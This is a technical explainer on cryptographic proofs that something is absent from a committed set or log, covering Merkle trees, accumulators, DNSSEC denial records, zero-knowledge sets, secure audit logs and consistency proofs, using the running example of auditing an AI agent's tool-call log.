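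One proof can cover several absent items. To show that 11 and 13 are both missing, the company uses their product, 143, and the equation −64 × 105 + 47 × 143 = 1. In this simple version, a (here −64) gets longer as the proof covers more absent items. *Batching Techniques for Accumulators with Applications to IOPs and Stateless Blockchains* (Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, 2018) gives a proof that stays the same size however many absent items it covers and requires no trusted manager.

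For a set of about a million members, the constructions compare as follows:

| Construction | Typical proof of absence | What it relies on | What the customer learns about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted Merkle tree, two neighbours | up to 38 hashes and 2 keys | a secure hash function and an honest sort | the two nearest members |
| Balanced search tree | about 20 hashes and 20 keys | a secure hash function | every member on the search path |
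| Sparse Merkle tree | about 20 hashes and a 32-byte map | a secure hash function | which nearby branches are empty |
| RSA accumulator | one number as long as N and one of up to 32 bytes | nobody knowing the factors of N | the remainder when y divides u |

### Denying that a name exists

When customer 50 gets her proof from the sorted tree, she also learns that the agent opened the files of customers 47 and 58. Ghosh, Ohrimenko and Tamassia note in *Verifiable Member and Order Queries on a List in Zero-Knowledge* (2014) that a proof from a pair of neighbours always reveals two members of the set. If the files were medical records, the proof could breach two other people's privacy.

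This problem arises on a large scale in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as `www.example.com` into network addresses. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, let the owner of a zone, such as all the names under `example.com`, sign the zone's records so that nobody can forge them in transit. The owner also needs to prove when a name doesn't exist, but can't sign a denial in advance for every possible name.

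DNSSEC's original solution is to sign the gaps between names. If a zone contains the names `alpha`, `delta` and `mail`, one signed record, called an NSEC record, lists `delta` as the next name after `alpha`. The server sends this record to anyone who asks for `charlie`, which would fall between them. The owner signs each gap separately instead of using a Merkle tree, an arrangement that Kocher's patent also describes.

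Anyone can use these records to list the whole zone. A request for a missing name just after `delta` returns the gap from `delta` to `mail`, and further requests reveal the remaining names. Owners who want to keep internal names private object to this. NSEC3, which became a standard in 2008, replaces the names in these records with their hashes. An attacker can still collect the hashes and test guesses against them without contacting the server again, and many host names are easy to guess. Six-digit customer numbers would be even easier to guess, since a computer can hash all of them in moments.

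Goldberg, Naor and colleagues proved in 2015 that this conflict is unavoidable. If a scheme prevents outsiders from forging answers and from listing the zone, the server must perform public-key cryptography each time it denies that a name exists, so it can't rely only on records signed in advance. They also designed a scheme called NSEC5, which gives the server a key that can produce these denials but can't sign ordinary records. An intruder who steals this key can list the zone's names but can't forge answers. NSEC5 never became an internet standard.

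Some large DNS providers instead sign denials on request with a key that can also sign ordinary records. RFC 9824, an internet standard published in September 2025, describes a compact way to do this. When someone asks for `charlie`, the server signs an NSEC record for `charlie` itself, with a marker meaning that the name doesn't exist. The gap in the record ends immediately after `charlie`, so it reveals no neighbour. But the key must be available to a server that answers the public, and an intruder who takes over that server can sign false answers.

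DNSSEC also gives a weaker guarantee than the trees do, because no single hash fixes the contents of the whole zone. A key holder can sign a denial of `charlie` for one user and an address for `charlie` for another, and both signatures will be valid. This weaker guarantee is enough for a user who trusts the zone's owner and worries only about forgery in transit. Customer 50 doesn't trust the company, so she needs a commitment that prevents it from giving conflicting answers.

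### Revealing only yes or no

In 2003 Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced zero-knowledge sets, which combine such a commitment with privacy. The company commits to a set and can then prove that any item is or isn't in it. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the proofs reveal nothing else about the set, not even its size. The tree is almost the same as a sparse Merkle tree, but each node holds a different kind of commitment. Bauer explains this step by step.

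The building block is the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a message m, the company picks a random number r and publishes:

```
c = g^m × h^r
```

Here g and h are public numbers, and the arithmetic again uses remainders, this time after division by a large prime. The value c reveals nothing about m. The company opens the commitment by publishing m and r, and can't open it to a different message unless it knows the number x for which h = g^x. If it knows x, it can choose any new message and adjust r to keep m + xr the same, which leaves c = g^(m + xr) unchanged.

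Zero-knowledge sets use this loophole deliberately. Each node v gets its own version of h, which the company makes from a random number e:

- For a member's leaf and every node above it, the company sets h_v = h^e. It doesn't know how h_v relates to g, so the commitment is fixed.
- At the top of each empty branch, it sets h_v = g^e. It knows the relation, so it can later open the commitment to any message.

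To prove that an item is present, the company reveals e for every node on the path. The customer checks that each h_v equals h^e, which shows that the commitments are fixed.

To prove absence, the company follows the item's path until it reaches the top of an empty branch. It then invents a new branch from there down to an empty leaf, and opens the adjustable commitment to match the invented branch. The customer sees a full-length path that ends in an empty leaf. The company doesn't reveal e this time, so she can't tell where the invented part begins, and therefore can't tell how close the nearest member is.

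This freedom doesn't let the company deny a member, because the nodes above a member are fixed. It also doesn't let the company turn an absent item into a member, because the company would have to show that an adjustable h_v is a power of h. To do either, it would need to know how g and h are related. As with the RSA accumulator, the scheme is safe only if whoever chose the public numbers did not give the company that secret.

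This privacy takes a lot of computation. Bauer counts five modular exponentiations for each node, compared with one fast hash in his own tree, which leaks information about other keys. Every path has the full length, so a path of 160 levels takes 800 exponentiations. Updates can also leak information. Changing one member changes the commitments along its path, so anyone who compares proofs from before and after can learn something about how much of the set changed. A company that commits to a new set every evening could avoid this by building each tree from scratch with new random numbers. If the size of the set isn't secret, a more efficient option is the "nearly" zero-knowledge set by Kate and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues describe. Every proof has constant size, but the number of members is public.

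## How can one prove that no entry in a whole chronological log matches?

Customer 50 could get a short proof because the company had sorted its customer numbers. The log of tool calls instead keeps its entries in order of arrival, because an investigator needs to see the sequence of the agent's actions.

Chronological order allows short proofs about times. If entry 4 has the time 14:02 and entry 5 has the time 14:07, the company can open both and show that they are neighbours. If times in the log always increase, this proves that the log has no entry from 14:05. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries*, call this "non-membership by insertion time" and contrast it with non-membership by an arbitrary key. A call to `delete_database` could have come at any time, so no pair of neighbours rules it out.

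### Reading every entry

The simplest method is to read all n entries and check them against the tree head, as the customer did with the agent's eight. Designs for AI logs also order entries by arrival. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what an AI agent does, arranges the leaves of its Merkle tree by sequence number and defines short proofs of inclusion and consistency. Neither kind of proof would show that the log has no `delete_database` entry.

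*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that stores one event per line in a text file and links the lines with a hash chain. An auditor runs a function that recomputes every hash, counts the events and reports the position of the first mismatch. The auditor can then filter the events by type, for example to list every approval to deploy a model. If the chain is intact and the filter returns nothing, the file contains no such approval.

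Reading all of a large log is expensive. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a price of $0.005 per gigabyte for searching logs on Amazon's cloud. A firm that produces 10 terabytes of logs a day would pay $50 to search one day's logs once. An outsider who didn't trust the firm's search would have to download all 10 terabytes.

Finding no matching record is useful evidence only if the reader also knows that the searched range is complete. In the system that He and Yu propose, each program numbers its records consecutively and signs them in batches, and each batch includes the previous batch's hash. When someone searches a time range, a verifier checks the signatures and the chain, compares the latest number with a separately stored checkpoint, and marks the range as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap.

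He and Yu call the result a "ledger-relative" verified negative because it covers only what the recording software observed and the log accepted. Their design also requires trust in the software that writes the records and the collector that accepts them. That may suit a firm checking its own systems, but the customer would have to trust the company she wants to check.

### An index built from the log

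The company could keep the log and build an index of it by tool name. The index could be a sparse Merkle tree, which has a leaf for every possible key. Each tool name would be a key, and its leaf would list the positions of that tool's calls in the log. The leaf for `query_database` would hold 2 and 6, and the leaf for `delete_database` would be empty. A proof that this leaf is empty answers the customer's question only if the company put every log entry in the index.

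Eijdenberg and colleagues call this arrangement a verifiable log-backed map. Each signed map head contains the map's root and identifies the version of the log the company used to build the map. The company also publishes every map head in a separate log, so customers and auditors can check that they have seen the same maps. An auditor can download the original log, replay it from the first entry, and compare the resulting root with the company's.

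This moves the full scan from the customer to the auditor. Eijdenberg and colleagues expect a small number of dedicated auditors to run the scan, while ordinary users rely on the short proofs. If nobody replays the log, the company can leave a deletion out of the map, and every proof that the leaf is empty will still verify.

Replacing the log with the index would remove the need to compare them, but it would create another problem. Suppose the agent makes eight more calls. In the chronological tree, entries 9 to 16 go to the right of the old ones, and the old tree becomes the left half of the new one:

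```
new root = H(0x01 ‖ old root ‖ hash of entries 9–16)
```

One extra hash is enough to show that all eight old entries are still there. In a tree arranged by key, however, new entries land among the old ones and change hashes throughout the tree, and the company has to account for all these changes to show that nothing disappeared. Eijdenberg and colleagues therefore say that a map on its own can't prove that its keeper only added to it. The tree in Laurie and Kasper's Revocation Transparency has the same limitation. It makes it easy to prove that a certificate is not on a revocation list, but not that every earlier revocation is still there.

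Tomescu and colleagues found that when a tree arranged by key grew from 2¹⁹ to 2²⁰ entries (about half a million to a million), the proof that it had kept every old entry took 32 MiB. A lookup in the larger tree needed only about 640 bytes. A chronological tree has short proofs of growth, but its lookups include every entry.

Their design, an append-only authenticated dictionary, makes both kinds of proof fairly short. It represents a set by a polynomial that is zero at each member, so the set {3, 5} becomes (x − 3)(x − 5). Adding 7 multiplies this by (x − 7). An old set is contained in a new one if the old polynomial divides the new one exactly, and the server can prove this with a short commitment to the quotient. Proofs of absence use the same identity as the RSA accumulator, with polynomials in place of whole numbers.

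One large polynomial would make each proof slow to compute. The server therefore adds every prefix of each member's binary key, so one missing prefix shows that every key beginning with it is absent. It can compute proofs for these missing prefixes in advance. It also groups entries into trees whose sizes are powers of two, and merges any two that reach the same size. A lookup has to cover every tree.

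This design needed 3.5 KiB for roughly the same growth that took 32 MiB in the key-ordered tree. Lookup proofs were much larger than before, at about 95 KiB for a key with 32 values in a dictionary of a million entries. Tomescu and colleagues estimate that showing a key had gained no new values would take about 40 KiB even with a billion entries. But each addition took a few seconds, the lookup test used 263 GiB of memory for about a million entries, and the scheme needs a trusted setup. They concluded that the design wasn't yet practical.

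### Letting owners check the index

Some systems divide the auditor's work among their users. In CONIKS, a design for a directory where people look up each other's encryption keys, the server regularly publishes the root of a tree arranged by user. Each user checks in every version that her own key is present and correct, so she will notice if the server drops or replaces it.

Hu, Hooshmand and colleagues calculate in *Merkle2* that if CONIKS published a new version every second, each user would have to download about 65 GB a year to check them all. Another system, Enhanced Certificate Transparency, keeps one tree ordered by arrival and another ordered by key, and its users can jointly check that the two match. Tomescu and colleagues object that this requires enough honest users and may take a long time to expose a mismatch.

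Hu and colleagues put the index inside the chronological tree. Every node above the leaves gets a small tree, arranged by key, of all the entries below that node. The node's hash covers the root of this small tree too. For the second half of the agent's log, leaving out the prefix bytes, this would give:

```
h56   = H(h5 ‖ h6 ‖ index of entries 5–6)
h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78 ‖ index of entries 5–8)
root  = H(h1234 ‖ h5678 ‖ index of entries 1–8)
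```

New entries still go on the right, so proofs of growth stay short. To prove that `delete_database` is absent from the eight entries, the company shows that the event's place in the top index is empty. If the log had seven entries, they would form complete trees of four, two and one, and the company would need a proof for each tree.

The system uses such proofs when someone registers a name. If Alice's first entry is at position 21, counting from zero, the server proves that her name is absent from positions 0–15, 16–19 and 20. She then knows that nobody claimed the name before her, provided the indexes are correct.

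The owners of names check that the indexes are complete. Suppose another honest user had already claimed the name "Alice" at position 17. That user's software checks that every index above position 17 contains the entry, including the one for positions 16–19. The server can't prove to him that the name is in that index and also prove to Alice that it isn't, because both proofs would have to match the same root. Each owner needs to check only one index per level, and only once, since later versions keep the old nodes unchanged. Hu and colleagues report that with a new version every second, one server could support about eight million users, 100 times as many as CONIKS. With hourly versions, CONIKS could support twice as many users as their system.

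This protection doesn't work for the agent's log, because the company's software wrote every entry. If that software recorded a deletion, the customer doesn't know the entry exists, so she can't check whether the index contains it. Only the company knows to look for the entry, and it has a reason to leave it out. Proofs of absence from an owner-checked index are therefore good evidence when every entry has an honest owner who looks for it. To answer the customer's question, an independent auditor would still have to replay the log.

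### Absent now or absent throughout

A valid proof from the newest index may not be enough to answer a question about the past. Eijdenberg and colleagues give a sample program for a database built on a log-backed map, whose log contains `set` and `delete` operations. Replaying a `delete` gives the key an empty value, and the lookup function then returns `None`, just as it does for a key that nobody ever set. A customer who asks whether the company holds data about her would get the same answer whether it had deleted her data or never held any. After a deletion, the `set` and the `delete` would remain in the log but not in the latest state of the map.

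A dishonest keeper could also change the index briefly. Hu and colleagues point out that a CONIKS server could publish a false version and restore the correct one in the next, and an owner who did not check the false version would miss it. To show that a key was absent throughout a period, the company needs either an index that can only grow or evidence covering every version in that period.

*A BUD You Can Count On* (Ranchal-Pedrosa, Littley and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to provide such evidence for a blockchain, a shared database that many computers, called validators, update in numbered batches called blocks. For each block, the validators sort the keys that changed and put them in a Merkle tree, whose root is called a Block Update Digest, or BUD. Each record in the tree contains a key's new value and the number of the last block that changed it.

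These back-references show that a key did not change in the blocks between two linked records. If the record for a key in block 40 points back to block 10, no block from 11 to 39 changed the key, so its value at block 25 was the one that block 10 set. If block 10 deleted the key, the same two records prove that it was absent at block 25.

A key may not have changed again since the block in question, so the validators also build summaries, called SuperBUDs, that cover longer intervals. Each lists every key that changed in the interval and the last block that changed it. If a key is missing from the summary of blocks 1 to 32, none of those blocks wrote to it, so one proof of its absence replaces 32 separate checks.

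In tests with artificial data, a proof from two linked records was about 453 bytes, and a proof with one summary was less than 800 bytes. Proofs that combined several summaries grew to about 12 kB. These sizes exclude the validators' signatures. Checking the hashes took at most 146 microseconds in 99% of cases.

The agent's company could treat each day as a block and each tool name as a key. A 32-day summary that lacks `delete_database` would then show that none of the daily digests contained it. But the scheme of Ranchal-Pedrosa and colleagues also relies on independent validators, which the company lacks. Every honest validator computes the digest itself, and a reader accepts the digest only with enough signatures to guarantee that at least one signer is honest. These validators do the job of the auditor who replays the log. If the company were the only signer, it could leave a call out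 of both the daily digest and the summary.

The validators may also discard the local record of a deletion after a set number of blocks. If someone later writes to that key again, the new record carries a marker instead of a back-reference. The marker proves that the key was absent for that many blocks before the new write, but, as Ranchal-Pedrosa and colleagues note, it "does not prove that the key never existed".

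### A flag carried up the tree

The company could avoid a separate index by storing a summary of the entries at every node of the log's own tree. Crosby and Wallach call this Merkle aggregation. For the customer's question, the summary can be a one-bit flag that is 1 if any entry below the node is a call to `delete_database` and 0 otherwise.

Each leaf gets its flag from its entry, and each higher node gets a 1 if either child has a 1. The company hashes each node's flag together with its ordinary hash, so that it can't change the flag later. Write f for a flag and s for this combined hash:

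```
h5    = H(0x00 ‖ entry 5)       f5    = 0
s5    = H(h5 ‖ f5)

h56   = H(0x01 ‖ s5 ‖ s6)       f56   = f5 OR f6
s56   = H(h56 ‖ f56)

h5678 = H(0x01 ‖ s56 ‖ s78)     f5678 = f56 OR f78
s5678 = H(h5678 ‖ f5678)

hroot = H(0x01 ‖ s1234 ‖ s5678) froot = f1234 OR f5678
sroot = H(hroot ‖ froot)
```

The company publishes `sroot` in its tree head. None of the eight entries is a deletion, so every flag is 0. To prove absence, the company sends the customer `hroot` and the flag 0. She hashes them together and checks that the result matches `sroot`. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, she needs a hash and a flag for each complete subtree, at most 20 pairs for a log of up to a million entries.

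Even if the log contains a deletion, the same method can prove that part of the log has none. Suppose entry 2 was a deletion and the customer asks only about entries 5 to 8. The company opens the root and shows her that the right half has the flag 0.

Suppose entry 5 was a call to `delete_database`, and the company wants to hide it. The company could correctly set f5 to 1 but give a node higher up the flag 0. Anyone who opens entry 5 with an ordinary inclusion proof also receives the flags of the neighbouring branches and recomputes every flag on the way up. Since 1 OR anything is 1, they get a root flag of 1 and a different root hash, so the check fails.

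The company could instead set f5 to 0, and the flags above it would then be consistent. This also fails once someone opens entry 5, because its contents show that the flag should be 1. But a proof for any other entry would pass, since the false flag is already built into the hashes. The check therefore works only if someone opens the entry that the company wants to hide.

In Crosby and Wallach's setting, the program that reported the event does this by asking for an inclusion proof after adding the event. The agent's log has no such program outside the company. Random checks by the customer would be unlikely to help, because if only one flag is false, opening 1,000 of a million entries gives her about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

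An independent auditor could check every leaf once. When the log grows, the flags in complete subtrees stay fixed, so the auditor needs to check only the new entries and the nodes above them. Customers who trust the auditor can then use the short proof. Unlike a separate index, the flags keep proofs of growth short and don't require a second tree to be kept in sync with the log.

The company has to choose the summaries when it starts the log. A flag for `delete_database` won't help a customer who asks about `drop_table`. Crosby and Wallach show that many other summaries work, such as a branch's highest payment or its earliest and latest times. If the list of tool names is short, the company could keep a flag for each one.

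For a long or open-ended list, the company could use a Bloom filter, a fixed-length row of bits in which each name sets a few to 1. Suppose `delete_database` sets bits 2 and 7. If bit 7 is 0 in a node's filter, no entry below that node can have that name. If both bits are 1, other names may have set them, so the company has to open the branch and look further down. These extra checks can make the proof longer, but a correctly built filter never rules out a branch that contains a match.

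Crosby and Wallach tested this on four million events from their department's servers, using 32-bit filters for program names and host names. Because of false matches, about half of the filter searches produced larger proofs than the worst case for an exact search. Using 64-bit filters made the proofs 15% smaller on average but took up more space at every node.

The same summaries let a keeper delete old entries and prove that it deleted only what a retention rule allowed. If the rule protects every call to `delete_database`, the keeper can discard any branch whose flag is 0, keeping only its top hash and flag. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted all events except those from one host, which removed 98.08% of the events and 95.1% of the tree's nodes. The remaining nodes showed that the deleted branches held nothing from that host, assuming the deleted leaves had correct summaries.

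### Proving that a program read every entry

The company could also scan the log itself and prove that it did so correctly. The program would be short:

```
found = 0
for i = 1 to n:
    leaf[i] = H(0x00 ‖ entry[i])
    if tool(entry[i]) = "delete_database":
        found = 1
output n, MerkleRoot(leaf), found
```

The company runs the program and sends the customer the output with a succinct proof, a short piece of data showing that this program, run on some input, gives this output. She checks that n and the root match the tree head, and that `found` is 0. If the company skipped entry 5 or replaced it with something harmless, the program would produce a different root. She also checks that the proof is for this program and not for one that always sets `found` to 0.

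Like the proofs for zero-knowledge sets, this one can reveal only the answer, so the customer wouldn't see any of the agent's emails. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) explains how a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, produces such a proof for an ordinary program. The zkVM runs the program and records every step in a table. Equations express the rules each step must follow, and the proof shows that the hidden table satisfies all of them.

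This method doesn't need an auditor to read the log, but someone has to check the equations. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* warns that such equations are hard to keep consistent with the computation they describe, and that mistakes have caused vulnerabilities. If the equations leave out a rule, the company may be able to produce a valid proof of a false result.

Proving that no entry matches also takes far more work than an ordinary scan. Measurements from related tasks give some idea of how much. *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025) presents ZKGraph, which proves answers to queries on databases of linked records. In tests on tables of 60,000, 120,000 and 180,000 rows, proving time and memory grew in proportion to the number of rows, while proof size and checking time stayed nearly constant.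 A newer system, *VerfGraph* (2026), handled tables at scales of up to 240,000 and produced proofs much faster than ZKGraph. Its proofs were larger, but still under 1 MB, and took milliseconds to check.

*V3DB* (2026) proves the results of a search for similar items in a committed collection. A redesign made its proofs about 3.6 times faster to produce in a small configuration that holds up to 8,192 items, and about 22 times faster in a large one. Checking them took less than 10 milliseconds.

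*Prezta* (2026) reports times for RISC Zero, a general-purpose zkVM, which it used to prove that it had applied an access policy correctly. Each proof took about 14 or 28 seconds to produce, with the jump due to RISC Zero padding the number of steps up to certain sizes. An empty program took 3.8 seconds. The proofs were 238 to 250 KB long and took about 15 milliseconds to check. A further step could reduce a proof to 256 bytes but would take more time.

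Scanning a long log would take many more steps. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes, so rebuilding the tree for a million entries of one kilobyte each takes about 20 million block operations, and the proof has to cover all of them. In 2019 Tomescu and colleagues estimated that proving the hashing of trees with about a million entries would need billions of multiplications, even with hash functions designed for such proofs. Proof systems have become faster since then, but the work still grows with the length of the log. The systems above might handle one agent's log for a day, but a large provider's log for a year would be much harder.

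The company can extend the proof each day without proving the whole log again. *zkStruDul* (2025), which presents a programming language for writing these proofs, describes a method in which each step first checks a proof that all earlier steps were correct. Tuesday's program could check Monday's proof and then scan only Tuesday's entries, so the customer would need only the latest proof.

*Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) tested chained proofs on business processes of up to 30 activities. Checking the previous proof added computation to the proof of each activity. An alternative, proving the activities separately and combining the proofs at the end, produced a larger proof. Producing proofs took 99.6% of the total running time. Checking took between 0.04 seconds for a small proof of one activity and 0.73 seconds for a combined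 proof of 30.

Each question to the scanning program needs a new proof. Tomescu and colleagues suggest instead proving once that an index is correct. The program would take the leaves of the chronological tree and of a tree arranged by key, rebuild both roots, and check that both trees contain the same entries and that the second is sorted correctly. Customers could then ask about any tool name and receive an ordinary Merkle proof within milliseconds, without trusting an auditor to have replayed the log.

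### What a program can look for

A search condition must be something a program can work out from an entry, such as "the tool name is `delete_database`". "The action caused harm" usually can't be worked out this way. An entry for `write_file` may contain the file's name and new contents, but whether overwriting the file destroyed a week's work depends on what the file was for and whether there was a copy. The company could run a classifier that gives each entry a risk score and prove that no score was above 0.9. This would prove something only about the scores, so the customer would still have to estimate how often the classifier misses harmful actions.

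Encryption causes a simpler failure. If entry 5 is encrypted, the scanning program compares `delete_database` with unreadable bytes and finds no match, yet the resulting proof is valid. Crosby and Wallach's design lets programs encrypt their events and sign a public label for each, so that auditors can check the summaries without reading the events. The auditors can confirm that the company included each label correctly in the summaries, but not that the label describes the encrypted event.

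Part of an event may also be stored outside the log. He and Yu's system keeps free text, such as error messages, in separate storage and records only a hash of it in the log, so a search of the log for a phrase in that text will find nothing.

A proof about a committed number can't show that the number is true. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), a trading agent proves that an order meets a rule without revealing the order's size. The proof takes 608 bytes, and an agent whose committed order breaks the rule can't produce one. But an agent that commits to a smaller figure than it later trades would still pass, and the paper's title refers to a "Source-Integrity Gap".

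If the company renames the tool to `remove_database`, a search for the old name will miss every later call. He and Yu reduce this risk by identifying each record format by a hash of its full definition. Changing a field's name, permitted values or units gives the format a new hash, so a scan can detect a format that the scan's author didn't know about.

The company can instead prove that every entry is readable, follows a known format, and names a tool on an approved list. This condition is stricter than proving that no entry names `delete_database`, because an encrypted, malformed or renamed entry makes the scan fail. The agent's eight entries would pass if the list contained their seven tools. But one of those tools is `run_tests`, and many test suites begin by deleting the database they are connected to, so a log that passes could still include a deletion.

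## How are deletions, cut-off endings and second versions of a log detected?

A proof of absence is valid for one tree head, and the company decides which entries that tree head covers. If the agent's log had a ninth entry that day, a call to `delete_database`, and the company removed it before signing, the customer's check would still pass. The company could also sign both versions and show her only the shorter one. Before she relies on the proof, she needs a way to find out whether the log was once longer or different, and whether other readers see the same log.

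### Chains, and keys that change after every entry

The simplest defence is a hash chain over the entries:

```
y1 = H(entry 1)
y2 = H(y1 ‖ entry 2)
...
y9 = H(y8 ‖ entry 9)
```

If the company removes entry 5, every later value changes and the chain no longer ends in y9. The customer can notice this only if she, or someone she trusts, already holds y9. If the company has not given anyone a value, it can drop the entry and quickly recompute the chain. An intruder who takes over the logging machine can do the same.

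In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey use a changing secret key to limit what such an intruder can do. They published the scheme in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the key can produce. It then replaces the key with a hash of the key:

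```
z5 = MAC(a5, y5)
a6 = H("Increment Hash" ‖ a5)      then erase a5
```

An intruder who breaks in after entry 5 finds a6. He would have to reverse the hash function to get a5 from a6, so he can't make a valid tag for an altered version of entry 5 or any earlier entry. The trusted machine has the first key, so it can compute all the later keys and check every tag. The scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the same secret, which stops the intruder from reading entries logged before he broke in. But he can still forge entry 5 if he breaks in during the brief interval after the logging machine writes that entry and before it erases a5.

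Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for logs. Bellare and Yee's design also used changing keys, and numbered the entries.

Ma and Tsudik also found that the protection depends on which tags are checked. Suppose the intruder alters entry 4, recomputes y4 and y5, and lets the machine write entry 6 with the key a6. The tags z4 and z5 are now wrong, but z6 is valid. Schneier and Kelsey let a reader send only the newest chain value and tag to the trusted machine, reasoning that a tag on the end of the chain covers everything before it. That reader would accept the altered log. The trusted machine will find the change only when it receives the whole log and checks every tag.

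According to Schneier and Kelsey, no such scheme can protect entries made after an intruder takes control of the machine, because he can then make it write whatever he wants. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, though it can reveal one, but only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted machine. Preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. If a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine is always available, the logging machine can send each entry there immediately and doesn't need the changing keys.

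The scheme protects an honest company from an intruder, but the customer is worried about the company. If the company also runs the trusted machine, it knows the first key and can rewrite everything. If an outside auditor runs the trusted machine, the company can still save each old key instead of erasing it. In an email that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey wrote that these logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

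### A log that stops too early

A plain chain doesn't reveal truncation, the removal of the latest entries. The values y1 to y8 are the same whether or not a ninth entry ever followed. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a system that screens AI agents' plans for editing genomes, gives the general reason: every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

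Truncation is also what an intruder is most likely to want, as Ma and Tsudik point out, because the latest entries recorded his break-in. Using a new key for each entry doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose he arrives after entry 9 and deletes it. He holds a10 but not a9, so he can't write a substitute ninth entry. If the machine keeps logging, its next entry will have a tag made with a10, but the trusted machine will check it with a9, and the mismatch will reveal the gap. But if he stops the logging, the trusted machine will find eight valid entries and no sign that there was ever a ninth.

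Schneier and Kelsey use a closing record to detect cut-off endings. When the machine finishes a log, it writes a final entry and erases its key, so nobody can later shorten the log and add a valid closing record at an earlier point. This works only for finished logs, and an intruder is likely to find the log still open, before it has a closing record.

Sequence numbers let a reader detect entries deleted from the middle of a log, but not from its end. A reader who sees entries 1 to 4 and then 6 knows that entry 5 is missing, but one who sees entries 1 to 8 can't tell from the numbers whether there was a ninth.

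A reader can detect a cut-off ending if someone else has kept a count of the entries. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues' software can check a log against a latest hash and entry count stored separately. In the version they released, however, one administrator controls both the log and the software that verifies it, and they warn that this person could truncate or rewrite the log and recompute the chain. To expose that, someone would have to publish the latest hash outside the administrator's control. A signed tree head can serve this purpose because it contains the number of entries. Anyone who holds a signed tree head for nine entries will reject a log of eight, but entries added after the latest tree head can still be deleted without detection.

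Ma and Tsudik propose a different remedy. The machine combines the tags of all entries into one, using a key that changes each time, and erases the separate tags. If an intruder deletes the last of nine entries, the only tag left still covers all nine. He can't remove the ninth entry's contribution because its separate tag has been erased, and he can't compute a combined tag for the first eight because he lacks the old keys. However, a reader must verify every entry to check one. If the machine keeps the separate tags to avoid this, anyone can combine the first eight tags, unless the designer adds a further mechanism that Ma and Tsudik describe elsewhere.

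### Signed statements that nothing was logged

A reader can also detect that the end of a log is missing if she knows when to expect the next entry. Ma and Tsudik note that a machine could log at a fixed rate, so that a lack of new entries would be suspicious, but events don't arrive at a fixed rate and padding the log would waste storage. Regularly signing a statement about the log, without padding it, uses less storage.

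Amazon's CloudTrail service records activity in a customer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail delivers a digest file every hour that lists the log files delivered in the past hour and a hash of each. Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous digest, which links the digests into a chain. AWS signs each digest with its own private key.

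CloudTrail also delivers a digest for an hour with no activity. The list of log files is then empty:

```
"digestStartTime": "2015-08-20T17:01:31Z",
"digestEndTime":   "2015-08-20T18:01:31Z",
"newestEventTime": null,
"logFiles": []
```

Without such a file, an auditor who found no logs for that hour couldn't tell whether the account was idle or somebody had deleted them. The file gives her an empty list signed by AWS, which, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, lets a customer "assert positively" that no log files arrived in that period. She can also tell if the digest file itself is missing, because there should be one every hour.

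AWS supplies a command that checks the chain. It starts with the most recent digest in the chosen period, verifies its signature and the hash of each log file it lists, and works backwards. If a digest is missing or invalid, the command reports the time range it can't validate. In one of AWS's sample results, all 63 log files are valid but one of 23 digests has a bad signature. An auditor who looked only at the log files might not notice that the logs' contents are unverified for about an hour.

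The statement covers the delivery of log files, not the events themselves. A call made shortly before six o'clock may be in a log file that arrives after six, so an auditor checking the hour before six should also read the next digest. Outages can delay digests too, and the chain may look broken until CloudTrail has redelivered them.

The account holder can also turn off the digests. In AWS's example, a customer disables validation at noon on 2 January and enables it again at noon on 10 January. CloudTrail creates no digests for the log files of those eight days, and the new chain begins with a digest whose fields for the previous digest are empty. The gap is visible, but the digests can't show what happened during it.

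The agent's company could make similar statements by signing a tree head every hour, whether or not the log has grown. Two tree heads with the same size and root but different times would commit the company to the claim that it had added nothing in between. The important difference is that the company would be signing statements about itself, whereas an AWS customer can't forge AWS's signature. The company could still lie, but it would have to decide to do so within the hour, before it knew which calls a customer would ask about.

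### From six entries to eight

Regular tree heads are useful only if the later ones extend the earlier ones. A consistency proof shows this. Suppose the company published a tree head at noon, when the log had six entries, and another in the evening, when it had eight. The noon tree combines a complete tree over entries 1 to 4 with a smaller one over entries 5 and 6:

```
       noon root                     evening root
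       /       \                     /          \
   h1234       h56               h1234         h5678

/    \

h56    h78
```

The customer has both roots. The company sends her three hashes, h1234, h56 and h78, and she uses the first two to rebuild the noon root:

```
noon root    = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56)
```

She then uses all three to rebuild the evening root:

```
h5678        = H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78)
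evening root = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If both results match the tree heads she holds, both logs have the same first six entries in the same order. Suppose the company had replaced entry 5 during the afternoon, which would change h56, the hash for entries 5 and 6. The original h56 would fail the evening check and the new one would fail the noon check, so no single value could pass both unless the company had found two inputs with the same hash.

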